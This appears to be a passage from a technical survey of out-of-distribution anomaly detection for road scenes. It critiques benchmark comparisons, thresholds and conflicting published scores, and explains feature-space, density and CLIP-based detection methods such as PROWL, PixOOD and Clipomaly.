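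The ten public images do not seem harder than the hidden ones. Using the same version of their detector, Reichard and colleagues measured an AP of 84.7% on the 60 images, 94.7% on the ten public images and 92.2% on the hidden test. RPL, the pixel detector used by S2M, has a hidden-test AP of 83.5% on AnomalyTrack and 85.9% on ObstacleTrack, compared with 88.6% and 96.9% on what are probably the public images. PROWL would therefore be more likely to lose accuracy than gain it on the hidden test.

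Sinhamahapatra and colleagues also claim that, on ObstacleTrack, PROWL outperforms supervised methods trained without negative data. Their table includes only one such method for that dataset, Maskomaly, which they ran themselves and which had an AP of 0.96%. PROWL with CutLER reached 73.5% on the 30 public images. Shoeb and colleagues' survey lists several detectors trained without negative data that scored higher on the hidden test, including DaCUP (81.5%), a version of RbA (87.9%) and PixOOD (88.9%).

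The comparison in the Fishyscapes Static column is fairer. PROWL's results come from 30 public images, and DenseHybrid's values (AP 60.0%, FPR95 4.9%) match those that Grcić and colleagues measured on the validation images. DenseHybrid's AP on the hidden test was 72.3%.

Sinhamahapatra and colleagues explain that the benchmark's evaluation code requires logits for a fixed list of classes, which PROWL doesn't produce. But Chan and colleagues define their pixel measures using one anomaly score per pixel, which PROWL does produce. Submitting PROWL to the hidden test would settle most of these questions.

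### Recall and thresholds in PROWL's results

PROWL's most impressive result is a 1.75% false positive rate on the ten AnomalyTrack images, but this rate may apply to a recall below 95% because CutLER's masks have gaps.

A small change in recall can greatly change the false positive rate. Reichard and colleagues report their detector's rate at both 90% and 95% recall. Between those two levels, it rose from 6.8% to 14.9% on RoadAnomaly and from 3.4% to 9.5% on the public AnomalyTrack images. An evaluator who accepted 90% recall would have reported less than half the false positive rate on either dataset.

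The survey by Shoeb and colleagues uses the strict alternative. It lists an FPR95 of 100% for the segment-based detector that uses SAM, because the detector's segments miss too many obstacles on LostAndFound-NoKnown to reach 95% recall without flagging everything. The same rule would raise PROWL's false positive rate from 1.75% to 100% if CutLER's masks left out more than 5% of the OOD pixels. Neither value describes such a detector well. Reporting the recall it can reach, together with the false positive rate at that recall, would be more useful.

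IoU and F1 also depend on the thresholds. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues searched for the score threshold that gave the best IoU on each test set and found 0.55 for AnomalyTrack, 0.60 for ObstacleTrack and 0.70 for Fishyscapes Static. They chose CutLER's minimum confidence in the same way. This kind of search needs the correct labels, so its best results show what the detector could achieve with a perfectly chosen setting. The main IoU results use one score threshold for all test sets, but the paper does not make clear whether those results use CutLER's default minimum confidence of 0.2 or the best value for each set.

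Sinhamahapatra and colleagues point out a more extreme case in Maskomaly, whose developers used the correct labels to choose the best threshold for each image. With a fixed threshold of 0.9, Maskomaly's IoU on the public AnomalyTrack images was 46.9%. Reichard and colleagues list 67.5% for that set, and the choice of thresholds may explain much of the difference.

### DenseHybrid's conflicting scores

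Published tables give DenseHybrid very different APs under similar headings:

| AP | FPR95 | Published by | Images | Negative data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78.0% | 9.8% | Grcić and colleagues | AnomalyTrack, hidden labels | Real |
| 51.5% | 33.2% | Grcić and Šegvić | AnomalyTrack, hidden labels | Synthetic |
| 35.1% | 43.2% | Reichard and colleagues | RoadAnomaly, 60 images | Listed as none |
| 63.9% | 43.2% | Sinhamahapatra and colleagues | Listed as RoadAnomaly | Listed as used |

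The first two rows describe the original detector and its later version with generated negatives.

The other two rows have the same FPR95 to one decimal place, which suggests that they come from the same experiment. But their APs differ, and the two tables also give conflicting information about the negative data. Reichard and colleagues cite the 2023 paper in which Grcić and Šegvić train both versions, so the citation does not identify the version. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues cite the original DenseHybrid paper, whose main text gives no result on RoadAnomaly.

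A copying error is one possible explanation. On the validation images of Fishyscapes Lost & Found, the original DenseHybrid had an AP of 63.8%, almost the same as the disputed 63.9%. Its results on Fishyscapes Static from the same experiment appear in the same row of the *Finding Dino* table. Someone may have combined the AP from one column with the FPR95 from another. If so, 35.1% is the correct AP on RoadAnomaly, and it may belong to the version with real negatives. This is only a guess, and neither number is a reliable basis for ranking the detector until somebody reruns it.

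Even a correct score for DenseHybrid applies to a particular trained network, not to the method in general. Grcić and colleagues used one network for AnomalyTrack and a different one, trained only on Cityscapes, for Fishyscapes. Network size can even reverse the effect of negative data. *Real time dense anomaly detection by learning on synthetic negative data* (2023) reports that hybrid training of a small, fast network gave worse results with real negatives, and suggests that the network lacked the capacity to handle them.

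### PixOOD's reversal

In the table by Hölle and colleagues, PixOOD's AP is 27 points lower on AnomalyTrack than on RoadAnomaly, and its FPR95 is 54.3% compared with 4.3%. Shoeb and colleagues list the same values for PixOOD on ObstacleTrack and LostAndFound-NoKnown, so the row appears to be for the right detector, but this does not confirm the results on AnomalyTrack and RoadAnomaly.

The direction of the gap is unusual. The table gives APs on both sets for 13 detectors, and 11 of them did better on AnomalyTrack, as one would expect from the cleaner set. The exceptions are PixOOD and PEBAL. The encoder doesn't seem to be the cause, because three other detectors in the table also use DINOv2, like PixOOD, and all three did slightly better on AnomalyTrack.

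A few large objects could explain the FPR95. Unusual objects cover between 0.5% and 40% of an AnomalyTrack image, and 13.8% on average. If all 100 images were the same size, an object that filled 40% of one image would contain about 2.9% of all OOD pixels in the set. Two such objects with low scores would exceed the 5% of OOD pixels that a detector can miss at FPR95. The threshold would have to drop until the detector caught part of them, which would turn more normal pixels across the set into false alarms.

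But missing two objects would not lower AP by 27 points. PixOOD must also have missed many more OOD pixels or given high scores to many normal ones. High scores on normal pixels would fit its results on LostAndFound, where de Martino and colleagues found that its AP fell sharply when they scored the full frame instead of the road. But RoadAnomaly also covers the full frame, so scoring the full frame can't be the whole explanation. About a third of AnomalyTrack's test images come from RoadAnomaly, and comparing PixOOD's score maps for these with its maps for the 68 new photographs would show where the errors are.

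Another possibility is that PixOOD's design suits RoadAnomaly in particular. RoadAnomaly's labels are public, so developers can test every change on it, which is much harder with AnomalyTrack's hidden labels. There is no direct evidence that PixOOD was tuned this way. Still, when results on the two benchmarks conflict, the one on hidden labels deserves more trust.

### Flaws in the tests for box detectors

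The tests for detectors that return boxes have different problems. In *FindMeIfYouCan*, Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) examined what they believe is the only benchmark in use for scoring an ordinary object detector's boxes. Researchers train the detector on the 20 classes of Pascal VOC or on the driving dataset BDD100k, then run it on selected everyday photographs from COCO and Open Images, which are supposed to contain none of the training classes. Every box on these photographs therefore counts as a mistake, and the anomaly score should separate these boxes from those on ordinary test images.

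Some of the images contain people, who belong to a known class. Others show dining tables, also a known class in Pascal VOC, but the labels cover only the cutlery, glasses and food. If the detector boxes a person and correctly labels it "person", the benchmark still counts the box as an anomaly that the score should flag.

Suppose that 10% of the boxes on the supposedly unusual images show known objects that the detector labels correctly. A perfect anomaly score would rank the other 90% above every ordinary box, but it would rank this 10% above ordinary boxes only about half the time, since both show known objects. Its AUROC would be 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 50% = 95%. A detector could exceed this only by treating correctly labelled known objects, such as people, as unusual.

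Image classification has the same problem. *In or Out?* (2023) found that objects from known classes often appear in test images for OOD detection, sometimes only in the background. State-of-the-art detectors often recognised these objects correctly, and the evaluation counted this as an error. Everyday photographs that contain none of ImageNet's 1,000 known classes are hard to find.

The box benchmark also leaves out objects that the detector fails to box. If a detector misses a camel and mislabels a car in the same picture, only the car counts towards the score. Montoya and colleagues used the confidence threshold that worked best on the known classes and counted the images in which Faster R-CNN, a standard detector, found nothing. When the known classes came from BDD100k, this happened in 59% of the Open Images photographs and 45% of those from COCO. When they came from Pascal VOC, the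 shares were 27% and 36%. AUROC and FPR95 use only the detector's boxes, so a result for BDD100k and Open Images described about 40% of the images.

Montoya and colleagues removed overlapping images, first with a program and then by hand, and added measures that use the true positions of unknown objects. Unknown recall is the share of unknown objects that the system finds and marks as unknown. Unknown precision is the share of all detections that are correct. They also introduced the normalised open-set error (nOSE), the share of unknown objects that the system labels as a known class.

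Suppose test images contain 200 unknown objects. A system marks 60 as unknown, labels 30 as known classes and misses 110. Its unknown recall is 30%, its nOSE is 15%, and the car gets no warning about the remaining 55%.

The cleaned benchmark also groups unknown objects by how closely they resemble known ones. With Pascal VOC, foxes and zebras count as near because the known classes include dogs and horses. Montoya and colleagues found that detectors locate near objects more easily than dissimilar ones but more often mistake them for known classes. A single average over both groups can hide how often detectors miss dissimilar objects or mislabel near ones.

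The benchmark has another weakness for driving when the known classes come from BDD100k, because the normal boxes then come from street scenes and the unusual ones from everyday photographs. An anomaly score could separate them partly by their surroundings, which would not help detect a crate on an ordinary road.

*Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) tests boxes on road images instead. It breaks its results down by object size and shows that a certain size range dominates each test set, so a gain on one set may only reflect better detection of large objects. The detector learns from unusual objects inserted into street scenes, and twenty of the inserted classes also occur in the test sets: nine kinds of road debris, such as tyres and cardboard, and eleven animals. Removing the labels from about 2,700 inserted objects showed that unlabelled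 outliers in the training images harm the detector's performance, because it learns to treat them as background.

### A checklist for a claimed result

- Identify the images by number as well as name. "RoadAnomaly" can mean 60 images with public labels, 100 with hidden labels or ten validation images.
- Trace each rival's score to whoever measured it, and compare AP and FPR95 together. If only one of them matches the original, suspect a copying error or a different version.
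- Compare the training data, including street scenes, negative objects and the encoder. Look for kinds of object that occur in both the negatives and the test.
- Find out who chose the threshold and with which labels. An IoU or F1 at the best threshold for the test set is an upper limit on what that detector would achieve in use.
- Check that a detector with an FPR95 actually reached 95% recall. For systems that depend on masks or boxes, ask how many unusual objects never received one.
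- Convert the false positive rate into false pixels per image, or false alarms per hour, using a realistic frequency of unusual objects.
- Look for known objects among the supposed outliers, especially people in the background.
- Prefer gains that appear on several test sets and for both small and large objects. With ten test images, a change in one or two of them can reverse a ranking.

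## Why distance in feature space can mislead

Feature-based detectors rely on ordinary patches producing feature vectors close to those of the normal examples, and on unusual objects producing vectors far from them. Either condition can fail. The detector misses an unusual object whose vector lies among those of the normal examples, and it raises false alarms on an ordinary scene whose vectors lie far from them.

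### The familiarity hypothesis

Dietterich and Guyer (2022) propose in *The Familiarity Hypothesis* that detectors using the largest logit as their score succeed mainly by detecting the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. Such a detector could flag a deer without responding to its antlers or hooves.

Many of the numbers, or activations, in a classifier's feature vector are high when a certain pattern appears in the image and close to zero when it doesn't. Suppose the logit for "car" adds up the activations for wheels, windscreen and number plate. An ordinary car might score 3 + 3 + 2 = 8, a deer 0, and a market cart 3 because it has wheels. The deer's antlers contribute nothing because the network never learned a feature for them. Dietterich and Guyer compare this limitation with a 1970 experiment in which kittens that grew up seeing only vertical or only horizontal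 lines were later almost blind to lines in the other direction.

To test the idea, they trained a network on six of CIFAR-10's ten classes. Images of those classes produced about ten features with activations above 1, compared with six for images of the other four classes. They then heavily blurred the main object in photographs from Pascal VOC to find which features depended on the object rather than the background. Features that normally respond to a known object and raise its logit explained nearly all the variation in anomaly scores across 857 images of unknown classes. In the most anomalous image, weak responses from these features lowered the logit by 6.2, while all other features that depended on the object lowered it by only 1.3.

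If missing features cause alarms, hiding a known object's features should make it look unusual. When Dietterich and Guyer compared blurred known objects with clear unknown ones, AUROC fell from 67.1% to 54.0%, little better than guessing. In a street scene, a pedestrian mostly hidden behind a van could get a high anomaly score because few of the pedestrian's features are visible.

Training on additional classes should help a network detect unusual objects, because it then learns more patterns. Dietterich and Guyer treated ten CIFAR-100 classes as known, then trained one network on those ten and another on the same ten plus 80 others. AUROC was 75.7% for the first network and 88.6% for the second, even though the score used only the logits of the ten known classes in both cases.

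They also predicted that the largest logit would work better than Mahalanobis distance, because each logit gives weight to the features relevant to its class. The largest logit did better in all five of their tests, with an AUROC of 88.3% against 59.7% on CIFAR-10. However, they used convolutional networks. Galesso and colleagues found the opposite with the transformer ViT-S on road images, so the advantage of logits depends on the encoder. Their result doesn't refute the hypothesis, since missing features can also produce a large distance.

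Cosine similarity ignores the length of feature vectors, although several studies that Dietterich and Guyer review found that unknown objects produce shorter vectors than known ones. Suppose a car has the vector (3, 3, 2) and an unknown object activates the same features more weakly, giving (0.6, 0.6, 0.4). The straight-line distance between them is 3.75, but their cosine similarity is 1, so a detector that uses cosine similarity, such as PROWL, would treat them as identical. The reviewed studies include an encoder trained without class labels, but not DINOv2, so PROWL may lose less information than this example suggests.

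A familiar object can also prevent the detection of an unfamiliar one in the same image, because it activates the features that the unfamiliar one lacks. Dietterich and Guyer recommend finding the objects first and scoring each separately. Pixel maps already separate most objects, but the problem returns when one mask covers two objects.

One longer-term suggestion is to train a detector to find anything of interest in an image, known or not. A region that looks interesting but activates few familiar features would then count as unusual. PROWL with CutLER comes close to this approach.

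### Feature collapse

The market cart still differs from a car because it has no windscreen. Sometimes the features preserve no such difference. Feature collapse occurs when an encoder gives visibly different things the same or nearly the same feature vector. If f is the encoder and f(a) = f(b), then any score s computed from the features gives

s(f(a)) = s(f(b))

No distance formula, density model or threshold can then separate a from b.

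Classifiers are prone to placing unfamiliar objects near known classes in feature space because they are trained only to tell the known classes apart. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect dogs using Mahalanobis distance, with an AUROC of 53.7%. The feature vectors of cats and dogs overlapped heavily. A network can separate cats from aeroplanes and trucks without learning what distinguishes a cat from a dog.

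*From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (Lang, 2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for the tendency of classifiers to mistake new classes for similar known ones with high confidence. The auto-rickshaw that Angus and colleagues' network labelled as a car may be an example. In a score map, such an object is as dark as the real cars around it. A threshold low enough to flag it would also flag many of the cars.

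To estimate how much information encoders lose, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate the feature vectors of normal and OOD images, then tested it on held-out images. A real detector has no OOD examples to train on, so they treat this classifier's AUROC as the best that any feature-based detector could achieve. When ImageNet was the normal data and a set of similar but new classes was the OOD data, the AUROC for the largest DINOv2 encoder was still below 95%.

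A linear classifier can only draw a flat boundary through feature space. A nearest-neighbour search or a curved boundary might separate some of the vectors it fails to separate, so Li and colleagues go too far in calling this error irreducible. But they also found that the error shrinks very slowly as encoders grow, so a larger encoder alone is unlikely to remove it.

The usual remedy for feature collapse is to train on more varied images, but the prototype bank may then need more examples to cover the same known class. An encoder that distinguishes a dog from a cat may also distinguish a new model of van from the vans already in the bank.

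### Do detectors answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues argue more broadly that neither feature distances nor logit scores measure whether an input comes from a different distribution. A feature distance measures how far an input's features are from those seen in training, and a logit score reflects how uncertain the network's choice among known classes is. The researchers conclude that using a classifier trained only on known classes to detect unknown ones is fundamentally flawed.

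Features that are irrelevant to what makes an object unusual can hide the difference. Suppose normal vectors have 384 independent numbers, each with a standard deviation of 1. Their squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean is 384 on average, with a standard deviation of about 28. If an unusual object differs by three standard deviations in a single number, this adds only 9 to its squared distance, which is hard to distinguish from normal variation. With ten numbers, the average is 10 and the standard deviation about 4.5, so the same increase of 9 is two standard deviations and much easier to detect.

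Li and colleagues measured this effect by using OOD images to choose which directions in feature space to keep, which raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. But the directions that helped with one set of OOD images made detection worse on others, so a developer who doesn't know what will appear on the road can't choose them in advance.

Logits can also mislead, because an ordinary photograph that fits several labels makes the network uncertain even though nothing is unusual. When Li and colleagues used logit scores to separate such photographs from OOD images, the AUROC was only about 60%. Conversely, the network was as certain about images of striped textures, which belonged to none of its classes, as about ordinary images.

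Li and colleagues also tested several proposed remedies. Adding a distance score to a softmax score helped with only some encoders and test sets. They then trained a network with two known classes, keyboard and porcupine, and gave it cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third class for everything else. The third class worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

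Other researchers measure uncertainty about a network's weights, for example by training several networks and checking where their predictions differ. Li and colleagues point out that this uncertainty shrinks as the normal training data grows, although unusual objects do not become any less common. In a small experiment with aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, more normal data made this kind of detection worse.

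These results support a narrower conclusion than the paper draws. Most of the experiments use classifiers trained on the known classes, whereas PROWL's encoder was not trained to sort images into the Cityscapes classes, so it is less likely to have discarded other differences. Li and colleagues themselves recommend pretraining on many classes. A detector can also be useful if what it measures usually coincides with whether an object is unusual. On AnomalyTrack, Maskomaly reaches an AP of about 93% without training on unusual objects. Many of that benchmark's objects are animals, which look very different from most road classes. The criticism matters more for objects that closely resemble a known class.

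### Density depends on the coordinates

Density models treat a patch as unusual if its features are rare among normal data. Le Lan and Dinh object that "rare" depends on how one describes the data.

Changing the coordinates that describe the data can reverse which of two points looks more normal. Suppose the normal data has a density of 0.4 at point A and 0.1 at point B, so A looks more normal. Density is probability per unit of length, so an interval of length 0.01 around A contains a probability of about 0.004. If new coordinates stretch the space around A eightfold and leave the space around B unchanged, the same probability is spread over a length of 0.08, and the density at A falls to 0.05. The density at B is still 0.1, so B now looks more normal.

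| Point | Original density | Stretching | New density |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 8 times | 0.05 |
| B | 0.1 | None | 0.1 |

The change of coordinates is reversible, so it loses no information. Yet perfect density models for the two sets of coordinates would identify different points as the anomaly, so more data or a better model cannot determine which one is.

Training an encoder also determines the coordinates in which distance is measured. If it spreads cars over a large region of feature space and packs fences into a small one, ordinary cars will have lower densities than ordinary fences. Whole classes may then look brighter than others in a score map. Stretching the entire space equally is harmless because it divides all densities by the same number. Stretching one axis by the same factor everywhere also leaves Mahalanobis distance unchanged, because the measured spread grows with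 it. But multiplying one feature by eight can change nearest-neighbour distances, and even which stored example is closest.

One remedy is to divide the density of unusual objects by the density of normal ones. Suppose unusual objects have a density of 0.02 at A. The ratio there is 0.02 / 0.4 = 0.05. The stretching divides both densities by 8, so the ratio is still 0.0025 / 0.05 = 0.05. Li and colleagues point out that this ratio never depends on the coordinates. Hölle and colleagues' detector estimates such a ratio, but it needs negative data. If the negatives differ from the objects on the road, the estimated ratio may be wrong even though stretching doesn't change it.

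Even with fixed coordinates, a more accurate model of the normal data can be a worse detector. Li and colleagues give an example in which normal values follow a bell curve centred at 0 and unusual values follow one centred at 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the normal data gives −2 and 2 the same density, although 2 is far more likely to be unusual, and its AUROC is about 86%. A badly wrong model, with its centre moved far to the left, rates values as more unusual the further right they are and reaches 92%. Choosing this wrong model would require knowing that unusual values lie to the right.

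They found a similar effect in real features. They started with a Gaussian for each ImageNet class and gradually replaced the measured covariance matrix with one that has the same spread in every direction. The model fitted the normal images less and less well but detected OOD images better at every step.

### Likelihoods of pixels and of features

The first density models for images worked on pixels, and some assigned higher likelihood to images from a different dataset than to images like their training data. Ding and colleagues report that Nalisnick and colleagues found this with models trained on the everyday photographs of CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers from the SVHN dataset. Ding and colleagues got the same result with a newer diffusion model.

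An image can have high density without being typical. A CIFAR-10 image contains 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. Suppose each number independently follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The image with the highest density is then a uniform grey square, in which every number is 0. A typical sample has a squared distance of about 3,072 from this square, and its log density is lower by half that, about 1,536. Yet random samples almost never come close to the grey square.

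Plain surfaces in real images can similarly receive a high likelihood, even though the pixel values are not independent. Ding and colleagues attribute the failures to background statistics and low-level properties such as colour, brightness and texture. On a road, a pixel model might score a blank sheet of cardboard as more normal than a leafy hedge.

They therefore model features instead of pixels, because a good encoder places images with similar content close together even if their pixels differ. With features from a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, their diffusion model separated the house numbers from the photographs much better.

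But a poor choice of encoder can bring the problem back. With ImageNet as normal data and wildlife photographs from iNaturalist as OOD, Ding and colleagues' model reached an AUROC of 99.3% using DINOv2 but 41.4% using MAE. A value below 50% means the model tended to rate the iNaturalist photographs as more normal than the ImageNet ones. Nearest neighbours also reached only 48.0% with MAE, so the density model was not the only cause.

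### Domain shift

Snow can make every patch of an ordinary road look unfamiliar, even though the road still belongs to a known class. Such a change in conditions, called domain shift, can raise anomaly scores across the whole road, while an unknown class usually raises them only on objects of that class.

Mahalanobis distance can exaggerate the effect. If all training images come from one camera, features that respond to the camera's colours hardly vary, and their measured standard deviation may be only 0.2. A new camera that changes such a feature by 1 then moves every patch five standard deviations away from normal.

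The survey by Shoeb and colleagues reports results on two obstacle test sets that allow a rough comparison. LostAndFound-NoKnown resembles Cityscapes in lighting, camera settings and location, while ObstacleTrack includes night scenes and snow.

| Detector | Negative data | AP, LostAndFound-NoKnown | AP, ObstacleTrack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RbA | Yes | 79.3% | 95.1% |
| DenseHybrid | Yes | 78.7% | 87.1% |
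| PixOOD | No | 85.1% | 88.9% |
| DOoD | No | 79.5% | 64.3% |
| JSRNet | No | 74.2% | 28.1% |
| Embedding density | No | 61.7% | 0.8% |

On ObstacleTrack, embedding density drops almost to 0.3%, the result that random scores would give. JSRNet learns what road surfaces look like, so snow and darkness may directly hurt its performance. Of the 16 detectors in the survey with results on both sets, all five that use negative data did better on ObstacleTrack, while nine of the other eleven did worse.

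This pattern suggests that negative data helps when conditions change, but the comparison is not controlled. The two sets contain different obstacles, and DenseHybrid's ObstacleTrack network was trained on more varied street scenes than those in Cityscapes. The comparison also cannot separate the effects of weather, country and camera. Separating them would require photographing the same objects on the same road while changing one condition at a time.

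Some ways of using negative data also make a network less reliable under new conditions. Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to give uncertain predictions on outliers. It was more than 10% less accurate than an ordinary classifier on altered images of known classes. They argue that developers should decide whether a system should cope with changed conditions or raise an alarm about them. A car should usually cope with a change such as snow, because a snow-covered road is not an obstacle.

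ATTA, a detector in Shoeb and colleagues' survey, is designed to separate domain shift from unusual objects. It first uses low-level features of the whole image to check for domain shift and adapts the network if necessary, then searches for unusual objects using high-level features. The adaptation nearly doubles the running time. ATTA's AP on ObstacleTrack is 76.3%, which is lower than DenseHybrid's, so adapting to each image has not made up for other differences between the detectors.

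### ADE-OoD and a wider range of normal objects

Street scenes contain relatively few kinds of normal object. *Diffusion for Out-of-Distribution Detection on Road Scenes and Beyond* (Galesso, Schröppel and colleagues, 2024) introduced ADE-OoD to test detectors on more varied images. The benchmark has 111 indoor and outdoor photographs, in which the 150 classes of ADE20k count as normal. The unusual objects include kites, pizza cutters and disc golf baskets.

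| Detector | AP, RoadAnomaly | AP, ADE-OoD | FPR95, RoadAnomaly | FPR95, ADE-OoD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RbA | 78.5% | 66.8% | 11.8% | 82.4% |
| DOoD | 88.6% | 63.0% | 13.1% | 36.5% |
| cDNP | 85.6% | 62.4% | 9.8% | 39.2% |
| GMMSeg | 57.7% | 47.6% | 44.3% | 43.5% |
| Mask2Anomaly | 79.7% | 18.2% | 13.5% | 86.5% |

cDNP's AP is 23 points lower on ADE-OoD, and its FPR95 is four times as high. A wider range of normal objects makes its task harder in a simple way. Its usual bank of 100,000 vectors holds about 5,300 per class when there are 19 classes, but only about 670 when there are 150. More of feature space also counts as normal, which leaves less room for unusual objects to stand apart.

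The drop may also have other causes. For ADE-OoD, Galesso and colleagues used encoders trained on ADE20k instead of Cityscapes, and the photographs and unusual objects are different. AP also depends on the share of OOD pixels, so the two AP columns are not quite comparable.

Mask2Anomaly's collapse is easier to explain because it suppresses anomaly scores on background classes other than road, which works on streets but not in a kitchen. Its RoadAnomaly result also benefited from negative data. RbA has the best AP on ADE-OoD but a very high FPR95, because it produces clean scores within objects but misses some objects completely. Catching those requires a threshold that flags most normal pixels.

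Nayal and colleagues report the same results for cDNP and also tested their clustering method on ADE-OoD. Its AP was 48.8%, close to its 50.0% on RoadAnomaly. The method stores no examples of normal objects, so it has no bank that could be too small for the extra classes, but it performs worse than cDNP on both datasets.

### Context and small objects

A transformer mixes information from the whole image into every patch's feature vector, so the asphalt next to a crate can have a different vector from the same asphalt on an empty road. A bank built only from empty roads may have no good match for that vector, in which case the score map shows a bright halo around the crate.

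Chae, Wang and Qin measured this effect in photographs of industrial products in *What Remains Normal?* (2026). They built a bank of DINOv2 features from faultless products, then let normal patches from defective products replace some of the stored ones. Both banks were the same size and were tested on new images. Average precision for locating defective pixels rose from 73.3% to 77.0% with the replacements. About 95% of the gain came from patches within two grid cells of a defect.

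The extra patches hardly affected whether the detector recognised a product as defective. They mainly helped it separate the defect from its surroundings.

Defective products are hard to collect, so Chae and colleagues also developed a version that needs none. They insert an artificial defect into a defect-free image, discard every patch whose pixels changed, and add selected patches from the area around the defect to the bank. This raised AP by 1.8 to 2.2 points on three datasets. Storing the same patches' vectors from the original image gave no such gain, which is good evidence that the changed context was responsible.

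The method also made real defects look more normal, and on one dataset it lowered the scores of defective patches more than those of the normal patches next to them. The ranking still improved overall, but a defect that was already hard to detect could become harder. Chae and colleagues did not test street scenes, where a crate's surroundings vary more than those of a scratch on a tile.

Context can also make a detector miss the middle of an unusual object. When Galesso and colleagues let the diffusion network in DOoD use neighbouring patches, it gave high scores at the edges of unusual objects but scored their interiors too low. They think the neighbours provided enough information to remove the added noise even from unfamiliar features. Processing each patch separately raised AP on RoadAnomaly from 67.3% to 84.7%. Each patch's features still contain some context from the encoder, but the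 diffusion network no longer adds more.

Small objects disappear for a simpler reason. Suppose a crate of 8 × 8 pixels covers a quarter of a 16 × 16 patch, and that pure road and pure crate have feature vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other. If the encoder simply averaged them by area, the patch would have a cosine similarity to road of

0.75 / √(0.75² + 0.25²) = 0.95

Its anomaly score would be only 0.05, whereas a patch filled by the crate would score 1. Encoders do not average features this neatly, but Galesso and colleagues also blame the coarse feature grid for DOoD's false alarms on small obstacles. DOoD's FPR95 is at least 27.7% on Fishyscapes Lost & Found, compared with 8.8% in its best result on RoadAnomaly. A finer grid would reduce the mixing, but the detector would have to process many more patches.

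### Deliberate manipulation

None of these tests used objects altered to deceive the detector. Small, carefully calculated changes to an image can alter a classifier's output. Dietterich and Guyer predict that such changes could easily hide an unknown object by raising the logit of at least one known class. They think changes that lower enough logits might also cause false alarms, but they did not test either prediction.

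*Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (2023) studies attacks on image classifiers that use a score, such as the largest softmax probability, to rank images from known and new classes. Attacks on feature distances should also be asymmetric, because hiding an object only requires moving its vector close to one stored example, whereas causing a false alarm requires moving a vector away from all of them. A larger bank of stored examples reduces ordinary false alarms but gives the attacker more examples to aim for.

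Attacks on digital images do not show how easily someone could fool a car's detector, because an altered object on a road would have to keep its effect as the distance, angle and lighting changed. But a low FPR95 on ordinary test images is no evidence that a detector can resist attacks, because an attacker looks for the rare cases in which it fails.

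## Detection guided by language, and how it compares

The detectors described so far learn what is normal from images. Words can supply some of this information, because some encoders place words and images in a shared feature space. The best known is CLIP, which has an image encoder and a text encoder trained together on pictures and their captions. Training moves each picture's vector towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. A picture of a road then has a high cosine similarity to the word "road", so the word's vector can serve as a prototype.

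Researchers use language in four ways to find unusual objects on roads, and some detectors combine them:

- The names of the known classes replace stored image examples, and a patch that matches none of them well counts as unusual.
- Words for possible anomalies, such as "deer" or "sofa", give the detector something to match unusual objects with.
- A language model examines the scene, or a description of it, and proposes what is odd.
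- Text prompts locate known things, such as road and sky, and the detector cancels its alarms there.

CLIP learned to match captions with whole pictures, not patches. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024) notes that OOD detection with CLIP does not involve locating objects, although industrial inspection with CLIP often involves locating defects. Detectors for road scenes therefore have to adapt CLIP to produce a pixel map.

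### Clipomaly: from class names to a new word

Reichard and colleagues fine-tune CLIP on the Cityscapes labels to segment street scenes, and build their detector, Clipomaly, on the resulting model. They call the method zero-shot because they train it without labelled anomalies, but like cDNP, it depends on thousands of labelled images of ordinary streets.

For each location in the image, Clipomaly computes the cosine similarity S_c between the image feature and the name of each known class c. It then applies softmax to the 19 similarities and measures how evenly the resulting probabilities are spread:

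p_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k)

entropy = −Σ_c p_c log p_c

Entropy is high when no class stands out. This can happen even when an object is close to several classes, because softmax scores each class relative to the others. A van that resembles both car and truck can therefore get a higher entropy than a deer that weakly resembles one class.

The published formula also allows entropy to vary only slightly. A location with a similarity of 1 to its own class and −1 to the other 18 has an entropy of 2.65, and the maximum is 2.94. Clipomaly rescales each image's entropy to run from 0 to 1, so some part of every image looks highly unusual, as with PROWL's rescaling.

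The next step is graph cut, an algorithm that divides an image into two regions. It starts from pixels already assigned to a region, called seeds, and searches for a border between dissimilar neighbouring pixels. Clipomaly uses the 10% of pixels with the lowest entropy as seeds for "known" and the 10% with the highest as seeds for "unknown".

An ordinary street therefore also gets "unknown" seeds, about 92,000 in an image of 1280 × 720 pixels. If a crate covers 0.12% of that image, the average share of OOD pixels in ObstacleTrack, at most 1.2% of the seeds can lie on it. The rest lie on ordinary things for which CLIP's output is ambiguous. The rule is much better suited to large animals, and Reichard and colleagues tested Clipomaly's detection of unusual objects only on RoadAnomaly and AnomalyTrack.

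Clipomaly then looks for a word that fits the unknown region. Candidate words come either from the Recognize Anything Model (RAM), a network that lists the things visible in a picture, or from a large dictionary. With the dictionary, Clipomaly keeps the words whose vectors best match the picture as a whole. It adds each candidate to the 19 class names in turn and finds the pixels where the candidate has the highest similarity. These pixels form a soft mask M, whose values are the similarities. Clipomaly compares M with the unknown region U:

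soft IoU = Σ MU / Σ (M + U − MU)

Suppose the unknown region has 100 pixels and every best match has a similarity of 0.5. "Deer" is the best match for 80 pixels inside the region and 10 outside, so its soft IoU is 40 / 105, or 0.38. "Hay" is the best match for 10 pixels inside and 40 outside, which gives 5 / 120, or 0.04. Clipomaly therefore chooses "deer". With RAM, it instead picks the word with the highest average similarity inside its own mask.

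Finally, Clipomaly gives the 19 names and the new word to CAT-Seg, a segmentation network that accepts any list of class names. Every pixel that CAT-Seg labels with the new word counts as unusual.

This last step can correct earlier mistakes. On an empty road, Clipomaly still picks a word, but it raises no alarm unless some pixel matches that word better than any of the 19 class names. But the step can lose an object that graph cut had found, if the object's pixels match a class name such as "vegetation" better than the chosen word.

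The source of the words makes a large difference on one test set and little on the other:

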